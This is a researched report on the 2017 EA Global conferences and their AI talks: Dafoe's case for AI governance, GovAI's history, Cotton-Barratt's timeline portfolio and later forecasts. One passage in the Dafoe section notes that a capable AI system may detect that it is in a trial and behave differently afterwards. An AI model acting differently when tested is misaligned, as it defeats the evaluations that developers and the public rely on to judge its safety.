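# The EA Global conferences of 2017 in Boston, San Francisco and London, and their talks on AI

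## What were the three conferences, and what record of them survives?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others, and then direct their money or careers accordingly. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's main conference series, EA Global. In 2017 CEA held three of these conferences, at Harvard in June, in San Francisco in August and at Imperial College London in November. Most speakers spoke about subjects such as global poverty, farm animals, gene editing and the movement itself. About one in seven recorded sessions was on artificial intelligence.

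Two organisations recur among the AI speakers. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied humanity's long-term prospects, and by 2017 its research included AI strategy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was a leading funder of work on AI risk. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short early investigation by Open Philanthropy, described it as plausible that people would build systems this century able to do many or even all human cognitive tasks.

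Three terms help in understanding the talks. AI safety is technical work to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. AI strategy was the 2017 name for research on how governments, companies and others should act as advanced AI approaches. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale and FHI, linked the two in his Boston talk. Computer scientists can design systems that are unlikely to misbehave, Dafoe (2017) said, but someone also has to ask whether developers in a race will have the time and the incentive to test them. AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, and the study of them. Dafoe's examples ranged from algorithms in criminal sentencing to the voting rules of whatever body decides how to deploy a superintelligence.

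Other speakers divided the subject slightly differently. In San Francisco, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, spoke of "misalignment risks" and "strategic risks", which closely match safety and strategy. The talk survives as Dewey (2017), *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), who spoke in London, distinguished deliberate misuse from accidents. A lecture from the following spring, Avin (2018), *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, used "AI security" for misuse and "AI safety" for accidents.

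### Why CEA held three conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran a single main EA Global in 2016, and fewer people travelled to it than CEA had expected. Its *Update on EA Global 2017* (2016), posted that December, concluded that several conferences, each within easy reach of a different region, would let substantially more people attend. The organisers expected at least 400–500 people at each. They expected most people to attend only one, but gave each event its own theme to make a second trip worthwhile.

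Boston was to be "Frontiers", on new and speculative causes. Its guiding question was what the next "Cause X" might be, an important cause that the movement had so far overlooked. San Francisco was to be the "Summit", mainly for people who had attended an EA Global before. The organisers planned some large talks there but wanted most of the content to come from workshops and side-room sessions that community members proposed. London was to be "Fundamentals", on the philosophical and technical principles of effective altruism. Its audience would include many economists, data scientists and philosophers who were fairly new to the movement.

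The plan was more definite by March 2017, when *Save the Date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco* (Labenz, 2017) announced two smaller conferences on particular topics and a broader one for the community in California. Possible topics for Boston's technology track included machine learning, digital currencies, technological unemployment and "moonshots". Nothing in either announcement suggests that CEA meant any of the three to be an AI conference.

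Of the three conferences, London changed most between plan and event. CEA first planned it for specialists who were new to effective altruism, but the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* (2017) advertised "an advanced EA conference with a focus on research and intellectual exploration". Experience in Boston probably explains the shift. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, May 2017* (2017) reports that speakers struggled to prepare talks for a mixture of newcomers and experienced members, and that the newcomers' presence often stifled deeper discussion. (The update is dated 1 May but was written after the Boston conference in June.) CEA was considering sending new people first to local groups or to EAGx events, sister conferences organised by community members. It also planned to filter applications more strictly, favouring people with the potential to work directly on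 EA projects or in fields like policy. The November audience was therefore probably more committed than the December plan implied, which matters for reading the survey results below.

### What was on the programmes

The Boston conference ran from 2 to 4 June in Harvard's Science Center. The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, opened it by arguing that effective altruists should consider what to do as a group, not only what each of them should do. He said a larger community could have more specialists and try more ideas that would probably fail. MacAskill also announced EA Grants, a CEA scheme to give promising people and projects up to £100,000. The geneticist George Church spoke on CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch on preventing catastrophes by dealing with smaller disasters first. Other sessions covered basic income, blockchains,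 the reproducibility of research and whether food technology could end animal farming.

The San Francisco conference followed from 11 to 13 August at the Innovation Hangar. As planned, much of it was about the movement itself, including how to market effective altruism, build its community and learn from failed projects. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt joined a panel on EA in the media. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, presented its top recommendations, and one speaker argued for a lunar colony. *Two different events, two different perspectives on artificial intelligence risks*, a blog account by a visitor from outside the movement, describes the AI speakers as among the best qualified in the world.

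The London conference took place at Imperial College from 3 to 5 November. It included a research poster session and career coaching from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. The philosopher Hilary Greaves spoke on whether people who want to do good should think as a collective or merely coordinate. Leah Utyasheva described work to prevent deaths from pesticide poisoning, and other speakers discussed biotechnology, lab-grown meat and world happiness.

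### What attendees told CEA

CEA surveyed people after the events and published a few of the results. The only figure for Boston is that 84% of attendees indicated that they had met their goals. The most common goals seemed to be learning about research, networking and meeting other effective altruists. The 84% is weak evidence because CEA did not publish the number of replies or the wording of the question.

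London is better documented. Over 500 people attended, and 253 of them, "almost half", had filled in the survey by the time of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, November 2017* (2017). (This update too bears a date earlier than the conference it describes.) Of those 253, 68% (about 172 people) had chosen a deeper understanding of EA concepts as one of their goals, and 83% of that group (about 143 people) had entirely met or exceeded it. These 143 or so people were 57% of the respondents and roughly 28% of everyone who attended.

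More than 250 people did not reply, and they may well have differed from those who did. People who enjoyed a conference, or who feel loyal to its organisers, are more likely to fill in the form. If attendance was about 510, the true success rate could be anywhere from 33%, if everyone who didn't reply wanted a deeper understanding and failed to get it, to 93%, if they all wanted it and got it. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone are not enough to narrow the range.

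Even with a full set of replies, the survey could have shown that attendees went home satisfied, but not that a talk led anyone to change jobs, fund a different project or take up a new research question. Attendees were judging their own understanding within days of the event, with no test and no comparison group. CEA described its interpretation of the results as early and planned follow-up interviews.

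In London, five CEA staff also held pre-arranged, 15-minute one-to-one meetings with about a third of the attendees. They discussed people's plans, answered questions and introduced them to others. Based on the attendance figures, that was some 170 meetings, or eight and a half hours for each member of staff. CEA's first impression was that the meetings were very valuable, and staff arranged to follow up with some attendees who looked promising for direct work, though CEA did not say how many. The meetings strengthened CEA's belief that in-person contact deepens people's engagement more than media or online contact does. That is plausible, but CEA was judging its own meetings, and the public record consists of talks, so it contains almost no evidence of what influence these conversations had.

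### The AI sessions

Dafoe gave the only Boston session wholly about the future of AI. Three others covered related subjects. Max Daniel spoke on "s-risks", the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Jason Matheny spoke on effective altruism in government, and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential.

San Francisco had five AI sessions, including Dewey's. In a talk that survives as Cotton-Barratt (2017), Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI asked what AI should mean for effective altruists. Katja Grace gave a session on AI safety, and two panels included people from AI companies.

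In London, Dafoe returned to give a second talk, *Preparing for AI risks and opportunities*, and Helen Toner reported on grant-making in *The Open Philanthropy Project's work on AI risk*. Avin spoke on near-term security, Owain Evans and Victoria Krakovna spoke on careers in technical safety, and Daniel Eth gave a lightning talk.

The table lists all of them. Running times are hard to find, so it gives the EA Forum's estimated reading time for each text.

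| Conference | Session | Speakers | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | The AI revolution and international politics | Dafoe | Transcript, 18 minutes |
| Boston | Why s-risks are the worst existential risks | Max Daniel | Written version, 22 minutes |
| Boston | Effective altruism in government | Jason Matheny | Transcript, 9 minutes |
| Boston | Effective altruism, existential risk, and existential hope | Max Tegmark | None |
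| San Francisco | What does (and doesn't) AI mean for effective altruism? | Cotton-Barratt | Transcript, 12 minutes |
| San Francisco | Potential risks from advanced AI | Dewey | Transcript, 18 minutes |
| San Francisco | AI safety | Katja Grace | None |
| San Francisco | Musings on AI (panel) | Michael Page, Dario Amodei, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Jan Leike, Owen Cotton-Barratt | None |
| San Francisco | Working in AI (panel) | Jan Leike, Helen Toner, Malo Bourgon, Miles Brundage | None |
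| London | Preparing for AI | Dafoe | None |
| London | The Open Philanthropy Project's work on AI risk | Toner | None |
| London | Near-term AI security risks, and what to do about them | Shahar Avin | None |
| London | Careers in technical AI safety | Owain Evans, Victoria Krakovna | None |
| London | The technological landscape of affective AGI (lightning talk) | Daniel Eth | None |

A later reading list from the Global Challenges Project lists Dewey's talk as about 30 minutes long and 18 minutes to read. At the same ratio of speaking to reading time, Dafoe's Boston session would have lasted about half an hour, Cotton-Barratt's about 20 minutes and Matheny's about 15.

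The EA Newsletter of July 2017 counted 27 videos from Boston, and CEA posted 30 recorded sessions from San Francisco and at least 24 from London. On a strict count, one session in Boston, five in San Francisco and five in London were about AI, which makes 11 of at least 81, or about 14%. Including the three borderline Boston talks raises the total to 14, or about 17%. Both counts leave out a Boston talk on AI as a tool for analysing humanitarian data. On the strict count, AI's share grew over the year, from one of the 27 Boston videos in June to about a fifth of the recorded London sessions in November. These proportions fit Ben Garfinkel's description a year later, in his EA Global talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), of work on AI risk as "a noteworthy but still fairly small portion" of what the movement did.

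These are shares of the recordings, not of the conferences as a whole. A five-minute lightning talk counts as much as a keynote. A good deal must have gone unrecorded, especially in San Francisco, where the organisers wanted workshops to supply most of the content.

### Recordings and transcripts

CEA had streamed the 2016 conference live, drawing 914 views on the first day and 575 on the second, and viewers stayed for about 15 minutes on average. Its events staff doubted that a stream added enough to recordings that people could watch later. CEA put the recordings, now the main part of the record, on YouTube, and the EA Talks podcast has audio. CEA also posted the sessions individually on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site.

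The dates on these copies can be misleading. The podcast gives the upload date. On the Forum, nearly all the Boston videos are timestamped 8:48 UTC on 2 June, which was before dawn in Massachusetts on the day the conference opened. The talks by Matheny, Cotton-Barratt and Dewey each have a second Forum post, dated one or two days into the conference, which may be the day they spoke. A count of Forum posts rather than sessions would include these talks twice.

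The written record is much thinner. Of the 14 sessions in the table, five exist as text, all from Boston and San Francisco. No London AI session has a transcript, though CEA's staff wrote under the London talks that they might add one, and invited volunteers to make it. Each London session has just a short written description. Dafoe's, for instance, covers only how AI will transform "employment, wealth, power, and world order" and how people might steer the change.

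Avin's London talk has a good written substitute. Avin presented the findings of a workshop on AI misuse that FHI and CSER had organised, and EA Global (2017) described the talk as coming "just before a big report comes out". The report was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, Avin and colleagues published in February 2018. Seven of its 26 authors had spoken in AI sessions at the 2017 conferences: Brundage, Avin, Toner, Dafoe, Evans, Page and Amodei. The report is a safe guide to the subject of Avin's talk, but not to what Avin stressed or how the audience responded.

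The San Francisco panels survive only on video. In one of them, "Musings on AI", Amodei, then at OpenAI, spoke with Toner, McCauley and Leike, years before all four became well known for their roles in running or overseeing AI companies.

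## What did Allan Dafoe argue about AI and world politics, and how did GovAI follow?

The transcript of Allan Dafoe's Boston talk is the fullest surviving text on AI and world politics from the three conferences. Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018, began with war, the subject of much of his earlier research. He wanted to show why a rare disaster can deserve more attention than a common one.

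### From large wars to extinction

Dafoe argued that a group studying the causes of war would ignore most of the harm if it rounded the chance of another world war down to zero, because the two world wars account for most of the deaths in the data he showed. He said the instinct is to study the most common kind of war, which today means civil wars with relatively few deaths. Some of his colleagues thought that democracy, capitalism and nuclear weapons had made great-power war obsolete.

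Dafoe then extrapolated beyond the wars on record. The sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in size makes wars rarer by about the same factor. If that factor were five, wars ten times as deadly would be a fifth as frequent, so each tenfold increase would double the expected deaths, and the largest possible wars would account for most of the total. On Dafoe's extrapolation, most of the expected harm comes from wars that kill a billion people or more. No such war has happened, as he acknowledged, so the conclusion depends on the pattern holding for wars far larger than any on record.

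A war that killed everyone would also prevent all future lives. In what he called a conservative estimate, Dafoe assumed a billion people alive at any one time for a billion years. At a century per life, that is 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one ten-trillionth (10^-13) would therefore save 1,000 lives in expectation.

He told the audience not to take these numbers too seriously and called them "thinking heuristics". He added that it is hard to know whether an action has even that small an effect. This is close to the standard objection to reasoning from tiny probabilities, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough payoff can outweigh any improbability, whoever describes the largest payoff wins every argument, however weak the evidence. It would also be impossible to tell an action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten trillion from one that raises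 it by as much.

The objection weakens Dafoe's arithmetic more than his case for working on AI, because he went on to cite a risk of several per cent. It still applies to individuals, because a person choosing a career needs to know how much of that risk one more researcher could remove. Dafoe gave no estimate of this in the talk.

### The survey of AI researchers

The figure came from a 2016 survey that Dafoe helped run. He, Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans released the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) nine days before the Boston conference opened. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 replied. Each respondent gave three pairs of dates and probabilities for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than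 human workers. Dafoe and his co-authors fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

Some respondents expected such machines within a few years and others not for a century, though most thought they would arrive within a hundred years, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes. In Boston, Dafoe stressed the near end of the range. Respondents as a group gave a 10–20% chance that the machines would arrive in the next 10 or 20 years, which he considered roughly right and more than enough to justify a lot of research. Cotton-Barratt used the same timelines in San Francisco.

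The wording of the question made a large difference. The researchers asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like much the same question. The median respondent gave that a 50% chance only after 100 years, according to Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution*, slides for a workshop that December.

Respondents to the survey also estimated how high-level machine intelligence would turn out in the long run. They gave most of the probability to good or neutral outcomes, but the median respondent gave 5% to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Dafoe remarked in Boston that few industries say their own work carries "a 5% chance of human extinction". That overstates the result, because the survey's category covered any extremely bad outcome and extinction was only an example.

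Later survey rounds changed the forecast dates more than the estimates of risk. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers from six publication venues in autumn 2023. The year by which high-level machine intelligence was forecast to have a 50% chance of being feasible was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Between the last two surveys, the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

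These forecasts still depended heavily on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that on the risk question closest to extinction, the 2023 median was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

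People who build AI have no special skill at forecasting it. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) warned readers not to treat the survey's forecasts as especially reliable, although he thought more careful methods gave similar dates. Experts have since underestimated AI progress in at least one field. GovAI (2026) describes a study of biological risk in which language models had already passed thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. Such underestimates help Dafoe's argument, which required only a fair chance that advanced AI would come early.

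### Time to test, and the race that removes it

Much of Dafoe's case for studying politics as well as engineering rests on a conjecture that he reported without fully endorsing. It holds that a developer who has finished an advanced AI system can test it the way drug companies test drugs if there is enough time, but that making the system safe is almost impossible otherwise. Dafoe's slides put the necessary time at two years and list the conjecture as one of several views of how hard safety is. These range from the view that safety is fairly easy, or is something engineers must solve anyway to make AI work, to the view that it is like building a spacecraft for a moon landing without ever having done a test launch.

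If the conjecture is right, safety depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. Suppose testing takes two years and the nearest rival is six months behind. The leader can release the system untested, or finish the tests and give the rival 18 months in which to release first. The rival then faces the same choice. Better safety research helps if it shortens the tests, but an agreement between the rivals would help even if the tests took just as long.

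Dafoe therefore turned to races. He quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who warned of a race in which developers cut corners on safety and said that governments would be much harder to coordinate than companies. The argument is strongest if safety work can happen only at the end of development, and the slides leave open whether that is true. If developers can do most of the safety work while they build the system, a short lead matters less.

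The comparison with drugs also has a weak point, because a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a drug, can tell that it is in a trial and may behave differently once the trial is over. In that case, two years of good results would prove less than they seem to.

Someone in the Boston audience also found the conjecture too optimistic, because people have argued for thousands of years about what a good life is. Dafoe replied that the conjecture is only about whether one person who knows what they want can build a machine that pursues it. He said that combining the wishes of many people is a separate political problem, and that deciding what they ought to want is a further problem.

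His research topics therefore included the dynamics of AI races, the effect of military AI on the balance of power and on stability in a crisis, and the economics of a world in which AI drives growth. By his count, five or six of the ten most valuable companies were already AI companies. Countries without a Google or an Amazon, such as France or Saudi Arabia, might try to build their own national champions, as China was doing.

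Dafoe declined to prescribe a governing board for AI when asked what one should look like. He said the UN General Assembly has legitimacy because every country has a vote, but it is not especially effective, and powerful actors may reject an ideal plan. He did want any body that develops advanced AI to have a constitution that commits it to the common good, enough transparency for citizens to see whether it is keeping to that constitution, and accountability, meaning a peaceful way to replace its leaders if it fails.

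The last of these looks the hardest to secure, because leaders who control a system far more capable than anything their critics have may be able to refuse to step down. Dafoe did not say who would force them to leave.

### What survives of the London talk

Dafoe lists the London talk as "AI Governance", 30 minutes long, and describes the Boston talk as "slightly more introductory". The only other written record of what he said is the short official description. The closest substitute is an interview he gave later the same day to 80,000 Hours, published as Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*.

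The interview starts with more immediate dangers than the Boston talk did. Robert Wiblin asked Dafoe what he would say to people who thought superintelligence was far off. Dafoe answered that the AI of 2017 could cause extreme harm even if algorithms and chips stopped improving, as long as companies and states kept adding data, sensors and computers. Unemployment and inequality could soar. Free trade could give way to rivalry between national AI champions. Governments could watch whole populations and repress them with autonomous weapons that would never refuse to fire on a crowd. Better sensors could reveal most of the submarines and mobile missiles that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate. The December slides list much the same dangers. People sceptical about superintelligence could accept all of this, so it was a broader case for AI governance than the Boston talk had made with the survey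 and the risk of extinction.

Dafoe also explained why progress might come as a surprise. Until the middle of 2015, AI systems were so bad at the Atari game Frostbite that a simple extrapolation would have put human-level play between 2050 and 2100. They reached it by the end of 2015. Training a system also takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that the hardware used to train the first human-level AI could then run about ten million copies of it.

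Dafoe was more guarded about arms races than he had been in June. Vladimir Putin had recently said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and the remark was widely repeated in newspapers. Dafoe pointed out that Putin was chatting to students about their science projects and had also promised to share Russia's AI. He told Wiblin and Harris that the danger is that a state may join a race just because it thinks its rival sees AI as strategically important, even if it doesn't think so itself. Careless talk about an arms race can therefore help to start one, which is a problem for a field that has to study arms races in public.

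### Could anyone slow AI down?

Audiences in both Boston and San Francisco asked Dafoe why, if AI might kill everyone, people shouldn't stop developing it, or at least slow down. He answered that stopping would mean giving up enormous benefits, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. He also said it was "politically infeasible", so it was not a viable strategy even if the risks outweighed the benefits.

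Dewey was less categorical, but thought effective altruists had no good way to change the speed of AI development, because so much money and pressure from the rest of society drove it. Slowing it would take a concerted effort by a much larger community. Dewey also doubted that a slowdown would clearly help, since researchers need fairly capable systems to do much of the work on safety. This objection differs from Dafoe's and would remain even if the politics changed. Dewey planned to train experts in AI strategy before anyone needed them.

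Dafoe explained the theory behind his answer in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, when he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Technology opens a door, he said, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". On this view, a society can refuse a technology only as long as its rivals let it. His main example was Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms and kept the country largely closed for about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon, and within about 15 years a revolution had committed Japan to modernising.

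Critics of this kind of determinism argue that treating advanced AI as inevitable denies citizens the chance to choose something else. Dafoe replied that people who want to change history need to understand where their effort will have a lasting effect. He was by then working for one of the competitors, which is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it.

The example of Japan counts against one country stopping alone, but much less against all the leading countries stopping together, because the pressure on Japan came from outside. The closest precedent for stopping together is the 1940s plans to put nuclear technology under international control, which Dafoe had discussed with Wiblin and Harris. He thought the world had come close to such control, blamed the failure largely on Stalin, and did not regard it as a clean test of whether binding control can work. He thought AI would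 be harder to control because it is worth far more commercially and its dangerous uses are difficult to separate from the profitable ones.

By 2026 politicians were proposing the kind of ban Dafoe had ruled out. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development ("Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...", Reason, November 2026). It has not become law. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure a more modest goal: global guardrails against losing control of AI. It argues that this needs both the United States and China. Dafoe's verdict still describes the law, but a ban is no longer outside mainstream politics, and Dewey's larger community has begun to appear.

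### From a Yale research group to GovAI

GovAI, the organisation that grew out of this work, traces its origins to the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which began at Yale in 2016 with Ben Garfinkel among its founding members. By June 2017 Dafoe was also helping to build an "AI Politics and Policy Group" at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. In the last quarter of that year, FHI announced a Governance of AI Program with Nick Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The programme took the name Center for the Governance of AI in 2018, which GovAI gives as the year Dafoe founded it.

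Dafoe drafted the group's research agenda in July 2017, between the Boston and San Francisco conferences, and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. In it, he asks what a leading AI company, governments and everyone else should do if the company expects to develop superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion, hacking or AI research itself within 6 to 24 months. He divided the research into the technical possibilities, the politics among those involved, and the institutions they would ideally build. He named four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, AI that does not share human values, and competition so intense that people gradually sacrifice whatever else they care about. He wrote that racing to develop AI probably makes catastrophe from AI that does not share human values much more likely.

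FHI, in its announcement, and GovAI, in its own histories, do not credit the EA Global conferences with any part in the founding. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that for years he had reassured friends that there was still time, because computers could not beat people at Go. When DeepMind's AlphaGo did so in 2016, he decided not to wait for tenure before working on AI, and he contacted Bostrom. The Yale group therefore existed before the Boston conference.

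The conferences may still have helped the group to grow. Just before the interview, Dafoe had been at a lunch table full of people who wanted to know how they could contribute. The agenda's acknowledgements also include nine other speakers from the 2017 AI sessions, among them Amodei, Leike, Toner and Dewey, but many of them already worked in the same small field and may not have met through the conferences. By the end of 2018 GovAI had five full-time researchers, and its team had given six talks at that year's EA Global conferences.

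GovAI left Oxford in 2021 because DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post. The university would not let him hold both positions, and the centre's status at Oxford depended on his. GovAI chose to become an independent nonprofit, an option it had already considered because it expected less administration and more freedom to expand. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours that he had been advising DeepMind's leaders informally and thought he could have more influence from inside the company.

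The move raised an obvious conflict of interest, and a commenter on the announcement asked how a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of companies like DeepMind. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would withdraw from the relevant decisions, that neither industry, government nor academia would have a majority on the board, and that it took no money from private companies. When GovAI relaunched, Garfinkel became acting director and Dafoe president. The advisory board included Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had appeared together on a San Francisco panel in 2017. CEA provided temporary fiscal sponsorship, lending the new organisation its legal and financial structure.

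FHI closed in April 2024. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London a year later and ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, according to GovAI (2026). Its funders include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. GovAI now runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington, and 18,000 people applied for them in 2025. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

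## How much of their effort did speakers want effective altruists to give to AI?

While Dafoe argued for one kind of AI research, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked in San Francisco how the movement as a whole should divide its effort if AI matters as much as many of its members believed. He assumed that the largest effects of present actions are on the long-term future, that AI may be the most transformative technology ever developed, and that people today may be able to influence its development. He also assumed that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could plausibly arrive within a few decades. He thought each assumption was likely but not certain, and wanted people to consider putting some effort into the possibility that one is false.

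Cotton-Barratt called the idea that everyone should quit their job and work on AI safety a "cartoon view" and thought it wrong for most people. Most would never have the specialised skills for technical safety research, and the most useful kind of work also depends on when AI arrives.

### Four possible dates

Researchers in the survey Dafoe had helped run gave such a wide range of dates that Cotton-Barratt planned for four scenarios instead of one.

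If transformative AI is less than 10 years away, a student who plans to complete a computer science degree and a doctorate before starting research will be too late. People who already have some influence over the likely developers may be able to help, but many others will have no useful way to take part.

With 10 to 25 years before AI transforms society, people can build careers, networks, institutions and academic fields. With 25 to 60 years, today's leading figures may have retired and researchers may have replaced their main ideas several times, so laying sound foundations for technical safety and governance matters more than laying them quickly. Beyond 60 years, some other technology may well have transformed society first. For that case, Cotton-Barratt suggested building broad institutions that help later generations work out what is true and act on it, and he thought effective altruism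 might be one of them.

He considered three simple rules for choosing among these kinds of work and rejected all of them. One is to do only work that seems useful no matter when AI arrives, but people can spot some of the best opportunities only if they have a particular scenario in mind. Another is to bet on the most likely scenario, but this ignores leverage, by which he meant roughly how much a year of someone's best work would change the outcome if a scenario came true. The last is to multiply each scenario's likelihood by its leverage and pick the one with the highest result. He thought this had some merit, but leverage differs from person to person and changes as others take the best opportunities.

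Cotton-Barratt preferred a portfolio, in which the community discusses each scenario's probability, its leverage and how quickly extra work on it loses value, and then spreads effort across the scenarios. The numbers below illustrate the idea and are not his. Each scenario's weight is its probability times its leverage.

| Transformative AI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Weight | Share of effort with logarithmic returns |
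|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years (by 2027) | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 | 23% |
| In 10–25 years (2027–2042) | 0.30 | 3 | 0.90 | 51% |
| In 25–60 years (2042–2077) | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 | 20% |
| After more than 60 years | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 6% |

If returns are constant, the thousandth year of work on a scenario is worth as much as the first, so all the effort should go to the second scenario, which has the highest weight, and none to the third, even though it is the most likely. But returns usually diminish, because the first people in a field take the most valuable projects. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of value, and an extra unit of work is worth the scenario's weight divided by the effort already going into it. The best division makes this figure equal for every scenario, so each scenario's share of the effort is its weight divided by 1.75, the sum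 of the weights.

Spreading the effort also reduces the harm from mistakes. Suppose the leverage in the first scenario is really just over 9, not 4. With constant returns, the whole community should switch from the second scenario to the first. With logarithmic returns, the first scenario's share rises from 23% to about 40%.

This arithmetic is also why Cotton-Barratt told people to look at what others were already doing. If the community put 80% of its effort into the second scenario and 5% into the first, one more person would do about seven times as much good in the first, even though the first has less than half the weight of the second.

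Cotton-Barratt argued that individuals should also consider comparative advantage. In his example, Harry, Hermione and Ron must each do one of three tasks. Hermione is the best at all three, but they need the assignment that gets every task done reasonably well. He applied the same idea across time, arguing that people in the future will see the concrete problems more clearly, while people today are better placed to start communities and institutions whose value compounds.

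The portfolio divides AI work among dates but does not give a figure for AI as a whole. Comparing AI work with malaria prevention would require similar estimates of leverage for malaria, which Cotton-Barratt did not attempt. He concluded that not everyone has to attend to AI, but that it is very plausibly a big part of the future people should plan for.

### Which scenario looks right in late 2026

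Counting from August 2017, the first scenario ends in August 2027 and the second in August 2042. Many of the best-known forecasts are now close to the boundary between them.

Several forecasters moved their dates in November 2026 after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found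 most informative.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated the result as a big surprise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%.

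Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a safety researcher, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he thought this was probably most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was progress in mathematics, where models struggled to add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours this autumn. Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better, because companies need methods that work more than they need new theory.

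Some well-informed people expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass all human experts before 2029, and put the median date for full automation at 2040. Erdil doubts that AI can keep accelerating its own development for long with a fixed supply of chips and data. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, and that AI that excels at this could still lack the data to master other fields. Anthropic has probably increased the computing power its researchers use for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

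Tadepalli also distrusts the polls in which some Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times faster. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That is a good reason to discount the polls, although METR treated them as very loose evidence.

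On balance, the evidence favours Cotton-Barratt's second scenario, a wait of 10 to 25 years. A company may build a very capable system some time before that system transforms the world, so arrival by August 2027 is less likely than the boldest forecasts suggest. Even Erdil's median falls within the second scenario, though that forecast leaves close to half the probability for later dates. The careers, networks and research fields that Cotton-Barratt recommended for this scenario were therefore probably well timed. Even so, the student who was "too late" for the first scenario would have had little time to spare, because a four-year degree and a five-year doctorate started in autumn 2017 would end in 2026.

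### The warning against naming a year

Cotton-Barratt thought it would be a terrible idea to tell everyone that AI was definitely coming in five years, even if it was. If it then took 25 years, people would remember the false alarm and ignore warnings later, when they mattered.

In the best-known forecast since then, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might surpass humans during 2027. Seven months later they added a note that they did not know when this would happen. They had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. A long tail of late dates in a forecast can make the median later than the most likely year.

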